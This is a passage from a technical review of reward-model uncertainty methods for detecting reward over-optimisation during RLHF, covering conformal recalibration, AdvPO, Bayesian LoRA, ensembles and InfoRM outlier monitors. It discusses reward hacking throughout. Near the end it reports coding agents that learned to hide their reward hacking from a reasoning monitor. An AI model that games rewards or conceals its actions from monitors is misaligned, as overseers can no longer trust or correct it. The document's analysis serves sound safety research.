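Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee because it is meant to change the distribution of responses. Suppose 10% of the held-out responses are padded, and the intervals contain the true rating for half of those and 94.4% of the rest. Overall coverage is then 90%, the guaranteed level. If training raises the share of padded responses to 80%, coverage falls to 59%, even with the same reward model and intervals. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make their intervals less reliable.

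The intervals also won't necessarily widen on unfamiliar responses. Their width depends on the spread of ratings the model predicts, and the model is extrapolating that spread if it has seen few similar responses.

One remedy is to reweight the held-out responses so that they resemble the new policy's output. Each response's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that such probabilities are usually intractable for sequences, except with models that generate one token at a time. A developer can therefore compute the weights for a language model if the held-out responses came from a model whose probabilities are available.

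The larger problem is that a few responses soon receive nearly all the weight. At a KL divergence of D from the old policy, n held-out responses are worth at most about n·e^(−D) equally weighted ones. With 10,000 responses, this is about 500 at a divergence of 3 and less than one at a divergence of 10. Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of 10 in their best-of-N experiments.

The alternative is to collect new calibration data from the current policy. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems. It uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses to sample for each problem, and periodically recomputes the thresholds from the current policy's answers to 200 held-out problems. The method reduced the number of sampled responses by 49–70% at the same accuracy. The conformal guarantee holds for any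 fixed policy, so it applies at each recalibration and weakens as the policy changes afterwards.

Fayyazi and colleagues can recalibrate easily because a program checks every answer. A learned reward model would need new ratings from people or a stronger judge, but perhaps not many. Recalibrating every 100 steps with 200 new ratings takes 2,000 ratings over 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback. Intervals calibrated on 200 ratings to cover 90% of cases will usually cover between 86% and 94%.

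A developer could recalibrate a Gaussian process in the same way, by multiplying all its standard deviations by whatever factor makes 90% of the new ratings fall inside the intervals. This would correct a uniform loss of variance, and a sudden rise in the factor would be a warning that the reward model's errors have grown. But one factor can't restore the difference in uncertainty between strange and ordinary responses if variance starvation has removed it. Rare failures could also go unnoticed. A flaw in 0.5% of the policy's responses appears about once in 200 ratings, so the ratings of all the flawed responses could fall outside the intervals and coverage could still be 90%.

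## Experiments that track uncertainty while a policy over-optimises

Testing whether an error bar would warn a developer in time requires training a policy until the gold reward falls and recording the error bar along the way. Static tests can't show this. The error bar gives early warning if it starts to rise before the gold reward peaks, but it may alert the developer too late if it rises only as the gap between proxy and gold reward grows. Several experiments don't measure this timing and show only that a policy or a selection rule did better when it took uncertainty into account.

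### Last-layer uncertainty during reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues ran the closest test in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They used the gold-and-proxy set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy and policy. The gold model labelled comparisons from two datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then trained the policy for 1,500 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, leaving out the KL penalty to make over-optimisation as severe as possible. They saved the policy's responses every ten steps and later computed the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty of each.

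Their uncertainty measure needs only the reward model's last-layer embedding e of a prompt and response:

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ.

The sum covers every response in the comparison data, and b is a constant. Apart from b, this is the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, a prior variance of 1/λ for each weight and a noise variance of 1. The experiment therefore tracks the uncertainty of a finite-basis Gaussian process through a full episode of over-optimisation, so it is a more direct test than the one by Xu and colleagues.

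On both datasets the proxy reward kept climbing after the gold reward had begun to fall. The uncertainty generally rose during training and was higher when the gap between the two rewards was larger. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same total size as the 7-billion-parameter proxy, tracked the gap less well. On TL;DR, disagreement among its models didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three didn't help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models were worse at predicting preferences.

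This is evidence of correlation, but almost anything that grows over a training run will correlate with a growing gap. If the gap grows as the square of the step number, for example, its correlation with the step number is 0.97. The KL divergence also grows during training, so a fair test would measure how well the uncertainty predicts the gap at a given divergence. Zhang and colleagues compare their measure with ensembles but not with KL divergence. They also set no alarm threshold and don't report whether the uncertainty began to rise before the gold reward peaked.

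An appendix compares the main measure with Bayesian uncertainty from a Gaussian process fitted to the same embeddings, using 2,000 randomly chosen training points. On the dialogues, the two behaved similarly. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. Zhang and colleagues treat this rise as a fault and prefer their own measure, which stayed low over those steps.

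The early rise could be a false alarm or a useful early warning. A policy may leave the training data, and so widen the error bar, before the proxy's errors become large. An alarm at step 100 would have come at least 400 steps before the rewards separated, or about 25,000 responses at the batch size of 64. Distinguishing the two explanations would require runs in which the policy drifts but the gold reward never falls. A simpler possible cause is that the Gaussian process had only 2,000 training points, so many responses may have looked far from the data only because the relevant comparisons were left out.

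### Problems with the measure and its theorem

M sums over single responses, whereas the Bradley-Terry matrix H sums over differences between responses. This matters when the two responses in a pair are similar. Suppose the first feature is length and the second is accuracy, and 1,000 comparisons each pair an accurate response, (1, 1), with an inaccurate one of the same length, (1, 0). These comparisons don't show whether people like long answers. With λ = 1, H leaves the variance of the length weight at its prior value of 1, but M reduces it to 0.001. If a policy then learned to write longer answers, M would give it an error bar that is too narrow, which could hide over-optimisation. Real pairs usually differ somewhat in length, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

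Zhang and colleagues justify their measure with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ, the error of a predicted reward is at most U plus a constant, where b depends on the data and δ. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, the kernel formed from the network's gradients. It also seems to have a gap, because the theorem bounds the error of a single reward, which comparisons can't determine because they leave its offset free. A corrected version would replace M with a sum over feature differences and bound the error of a reward difference.

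The constant is an upper limit on the error in the embedding itself. Zhang and colleagues drop it because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. But the actual error may be close to zero on ordinary responses and close to the limit on strange ones, and U doesn't capture this difference.

### Penalising the uncertainty of the average response

The main purpose of the work was to train better policies. The method, AdvPO, lets an imagined adversary choose the worst reward weights within the confidence region and then trains the policy against them. The adversary's choice has a closed form, so the policy maximises, apart from any KL penalty,

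gᵀθ̂ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Here θ̂ contains the fitted reward weights, and g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of acceptable reference responses, such as those annotators chose.

AdvPO's penalty applies to the average response, whereas earlier methods penalised each response separately. If half of the responses deviate from the reference by v and the other half by −v, the average deviation is zero and AdvPO applies no penalty. This makes sense for the average reward, because the errors also cancel when the reward is linear. But detecting individual bad responses still requires an error bar for each response.

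In the gold-and-proxy experiment, AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the uncertainty stable. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarisation prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two judgements conflicted or the result was a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first-named method.

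| Comparison | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against a separate penalty for each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Separate penalty for each response against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

Much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, because the lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them. With 100 prompts, chance would produce a lead of at least 16 points about one time in eight. On dialogues, the separate penalty's lead over PPO is also small enough to be due to chance.

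Zhang and colleagues also chose the final checkpoint differently for each method. For PPO, they took the one with the highest reward on validation prompts, which is a poor rule if the policy is exploiting that reward. For AdvPO, they took one with a high reward and no continuing rise in uncertainty. This second rule is a simple training monitor, and it may account for part of the improvement. Applying it to PPO would have tested the monitor separately from the penalty.

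### Uncertainty in the adapter weights

A last-layer head treats the embedding as known. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also allow for uncertainty inside the network. They fine-tuned a reward model with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a trainable product of two much smaller matrices to each adapted one. They then applied a Laplace approximation to these added weights. If J is the gradient of the reward with respect to the added weights and Σ is their posterior covariance, the reward has variance

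JᵀΣJ.

This is also a finite-basis Gaussian process, but its basis functions are the entries of J. The error bar can therefore widen when a response affects the hidden layers in an unfamiliar way, even if its final embedding is typical. However, each response needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass.

The experiment used best-of-N selection. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model scored them, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the selected responses. Without an uncertainty penalty, the gold reward began to fall at very large N. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the proxy reward gave considerably higher gold rewards, and the penalties grew as N increased.

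The variance penalty did slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty, especially at smaller N, possibly because each prompt's reward has a free offset. Suppose the offset has a variance of 9 and is independent of everything else, and two responses have variances of 0.01 and 1 of their own. Their total variances are 9.01 and 10, which differ by 0.99, the same as without the offset. Their standard deviations are 3.00 and 3.16, which differ by 0.16, compared with 0.9 without the offset. The offset therefore removes most of the standard-deviation penalty's power to separate the two responses.

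These results show better selection and an uncertainty that grows with optimisation pressure, but they don't include a training run. In best-of-N, every candidate comes from the starting policy, so the error bars were never tested on text that this policy would almost never generate.

### What ensembles miss

Before these methods, developers mostly measured uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. Yang and colleagues summarise the two main studies. Coste and colleagues showed in the gold-and-proxy set-up that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, whether the developer uses the average score, the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but noticed that a policy can exploit all the members at once.

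Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal errors that they share. Suppose the members overrate a response by 2 on average, and their individual errors vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ensemble's uncertainty is then about 0.1, even though its score is wrong by about 2. The policy that filled half of its responses with lists exploited an error of this kind. Both studies are evidence that ensembles improve the final policy, but the second is also evidence against using disagreement to monitor over-optimisation.

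Newer results make the case for using disagreement look even weaker. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares its reward model, InfoRM, with ensembles that use each of Coste's three rules, across four language models and four sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, so the three rules can be ranked only by how close they came to it. Subtracting the variance was never the best rule in any of the 16 combinations of model and prompt set. The plain average did best on all four prompt sets with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the lowest score did best on all four with the two Llama models. On one prompt set with Mistral, InfoRM beat the plain average in 40% of comparisons and the variance penalty in 50%. This evidence is indirect because the ensembles were not compared with each other, but it suggests that much of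 an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging and not from knowing where its members disagree.

Ensembles that need less compute haven't solved the problem either. AdvPO beat an ensemble of five LoRA adapters by 65.5% to 19% on dialogues and by 84% to 16% on summaries. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports that combining ensemble disagreement with disagreement among annotators reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. But that experiment used grid worlds and simulated robots, where the agent's situation is much easier to describe than a piece of text.

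### Counting outliers in a compressed embedding

InfoRM compresses the language model's output into 128 or 256 numbers before it predicts a reward. Training rewards the model for predicting preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the text, through a KL divergence between the compressed embedding and a standard Gaussian. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Embed responses from the starting policy, and compute their mean and covariance.
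2. For each response from the current policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to that mean.
3. Compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance should follow if the starting policy's embeddings are Gaussian.
4. Flag the response if a distance this large would have a probability below 0.01, and record the flagged share.

With 128 dimensions, the average squared distance for the starting policy is 128, and the threshold of about 168 in theory flags 1% of its responses. If an easily detected flaw appears in 2% of responses, the flagged share rises to about 3%. The share is also sensitive to small changes that affect every response. If the variance of the policy's embeddings grows by 10% in every direction, the share rises to about 7%, and if it grows by 30%, to about 45%. A high share could therefore mean many bad responses or a slight, harmless change in style.

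The monitor may also flag more than 1% of the starting policy's own responses. The method discards that policy's most extreme embeddings before the test to make the rest look more Gaussian, and this shrinks the estimated covariance. A developer should measure the real false-alarm rate on fresh responses from the starting policy before choosing an alarm level.

In the experiments, the flagged share stayed low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later, when visible clusters of outliers appeared. In separate plots, the win rate of policies trained on an ordinary reward model fell late in training. The researchers had no gold reward, so they used GPT-4 to judge win rates and identify hacked responses. They told it to look for severe repetition, needless refusals and off-topic answers. We expect such conspicuous faults to stand out in almost any embedding. These criteria don't cover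 fluent answers that contain false claims.

The strongest evidence for a practical monitor is an early-stopping test with Llama2-7B in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Stopping when the flagged share indicated hacking produced a substantially better policy than training for the full run, and a better one than training with a KL penalty. The signal therefore came early enough to be useful on the two sets of prompts in the test. However, the paper doesn't specify the stopping threshold or how long before or after the peak the signal came. It also doesn't compare the result with stopping at a fixed KL divergence, the obvious alternative.

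Outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, and the researchers conclude that their statistic works only with InfoRM. An ordinary embedding was enough in AdvPO, but that evidence concerns how average uncertainty changes over a run, while the InfoRM comparison concerns which individual responses are bad. Average uncertainty can rise with the gap even if many of the most unusual responses are fine. A last-layer monitor on an ordinary reward model may therefore be better at showing that something has changed than at identifying which responses to inspect.

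### Mahalanobis distance and posterior variance

Mahalanobis distance and the posterior variance of a last-layer head have nearly the same formula. Suppose annotators compared pairs of responses that were independent draws from the starting policy, and let C be the covariance of the embeddings among responses to the same prompt. The difference u between two independent draws has average outer product E[uuᵀ] = 2C. With n comparisons and an average weight q = p(1 − p), the matrix H is then roughly 2nqC once the data outweigh the prior. The variance of a reward difference with features v becomes

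vᵀH⁻¹v ≈ vᵀC⁻¹v / (2nq).

If v is a response's deviation from the average, the numerator is a squared Mahalanobis distance. With 62,000 comparisons at q = 0.25, the variance is this squared distance divided by 31,000, so both rank responses in the same order.

This requires the comparisons and the starting policy to have similar distributions. They often don't, and the two statistics can then support opposite conclusions. For example, two features might be independent of all the others, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and a response might deviate from the average by 1 in one of the two.

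| Feature | Added to the squared distance | Added to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Varies widely in the comparisons (variance 1), hardly at all in the starting policy (variance 0.01) | 100 | 0.00003 |
| Never differs within a compared pair, varies widely in the starting policy (variance 1) | 1 | 1 |

InfoRM's monitor would flag the first feature, even though annotators have judged it thousands of times, and miss the second, even though nobody knows how it affects the reward. The posterior variance has better reference data for detecting unsupported rewards. Mahalanobis distance is better for detecting any change in the policy, including a move towards a flaw that annotators have consistently failed to notice.

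*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a similar derivation to argue that penalising the distance is equivalent to pessimism about the reward. The argument assumes that the compared responses come from the starting policy. But in the paper's main experiments, the starting policies were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets, which contain responses from another language model. The derivation also replaces the worst case for the average reward with the average of the worst cases for each response, and the example with v and −v shows that these are not equal. The equivalence is therefore at best approximate, though this doesn't affect the measured results.

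InfoRM's matrix is also smaller, with at most 256 rows compared with about 4,096 for a typical 7-billion-parameter reward model. At 256 rows, a query takes about 130,000 operations and the matrix takes up 262 kB at four bytes per entry. Such a small basis makes variance starvation more likely if the developer uses it to compute a posterior variance, but it doesn't affect a distance in the same way.

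### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the hidden features that a frozen reward model computes for ordinary responses. The small network should make larger errors on unusual responses, so they use its squared error as the uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. This requires no covariance matrix. The method reverses an older exploration technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions are poor.

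They tested it in best-of-N selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the small network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Task | Reward alone | Uncertainty alone | Reward minus uncertainty |
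|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from selecting among many candidates. On the two unfamiliar tasks, though, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. This indicates that the reward model was of little use there, and an accurate error bar would ideally have shown that all its scores were unreliable. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer the reward model scores highest is long, wrong and lacks the required final line, while the penalised choice is short, correct and in the expected format. A method that selects typical responses will tend to select the usual format even when it can't detect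 errors in reasoning.

In their tests of different designs, a larger network reproduced the hidden features more accurately, with an error of 0.127 instead of 0.24 to 0.28, but selection got slightly worse. This is probably because the network also learned to predict the features of unusual responses, which left little error to detect. The effect resembles variance starvation, although the mechanism is different. The choice of features mattered more than network size. When the small network learned to reproduce features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features in the same test.

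Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear case, that their rule beats ordinary best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log N). Like the LoRA experiment, the study shows better selection among responses from a fixed policy. Its reference data are the policy's own earlier responses, so its measure is closer to Mahalanobis distance than to posterior variance. The study does not train the policy, so it cannot show whether an alarm would come early or late.

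### Monitoring during training

In April 2026, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, surveyed methods for detecting reward hacking, including those that work during training. Their table of detection methods lists five approaches for this stage:

- tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy
- altering the policy's outputs to see whether the reward responds more to formatting than to meaning
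- training a second network to recognise exploitation in the reward model's hidden features
- looking for outliers in a compressed or factored embedding, as an earlier version of InfoRM did
- watching for a sharp drop in the size of the activations in the policy's final layer.

The table includes neither posterior variance nor ensemble disagreement. Wang and colleagues consider the last approach especially suitable for continuous use because it needs only activations the forward pass already produces. Like Gao and colleagues, they warn that a harmful change may barely affect the KL divergence. Their section on training-time monitoring gives no detection delays or false-alarm rates for any of the five methods.

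A statistic can also lose its value once training optimises against it. The clearest example comes from coding agents, where a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only their actions. When training began to penalise what the monitor found, the agents learned to hack without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reward error bar could fail in the same way. The uncertainty stayed flat under AdvPO, but the training objective included it, so the flat line is weak evidence that the policy was safe. Early stopping optimises against the statistic less, because the policy never receives a gradient from it. Some optimisation remains if a developer runs many training runs and keeps the ones with no alarm.

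None of the experiments on language models reports a detection delay in training steps or the share of healthy runs that would trigger an alarm. Measuring both would take many more runs. A developer would fix the alarm threshold in advance, then record how many steps separate the alarm from the gold reward's peak in runs that over-optimise, and how often the alarm sounds in healthy runs. Even with no false alarms in 30 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Each PPO run took Zhang and colleagues about two days on eight A100 accelerators, so 30 runs would take about 11,500 accelerator-hours. That is expensive for an academic group but not for a company that trains large models.

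All of these runs were research experiments, with policies and reward models of at most 13 billion parameters. Production runs may use several reward signals at once and replace the reward model partway through. Either difference would change the normal level of uncertainty, so a threshold from a small research run may not carry over.
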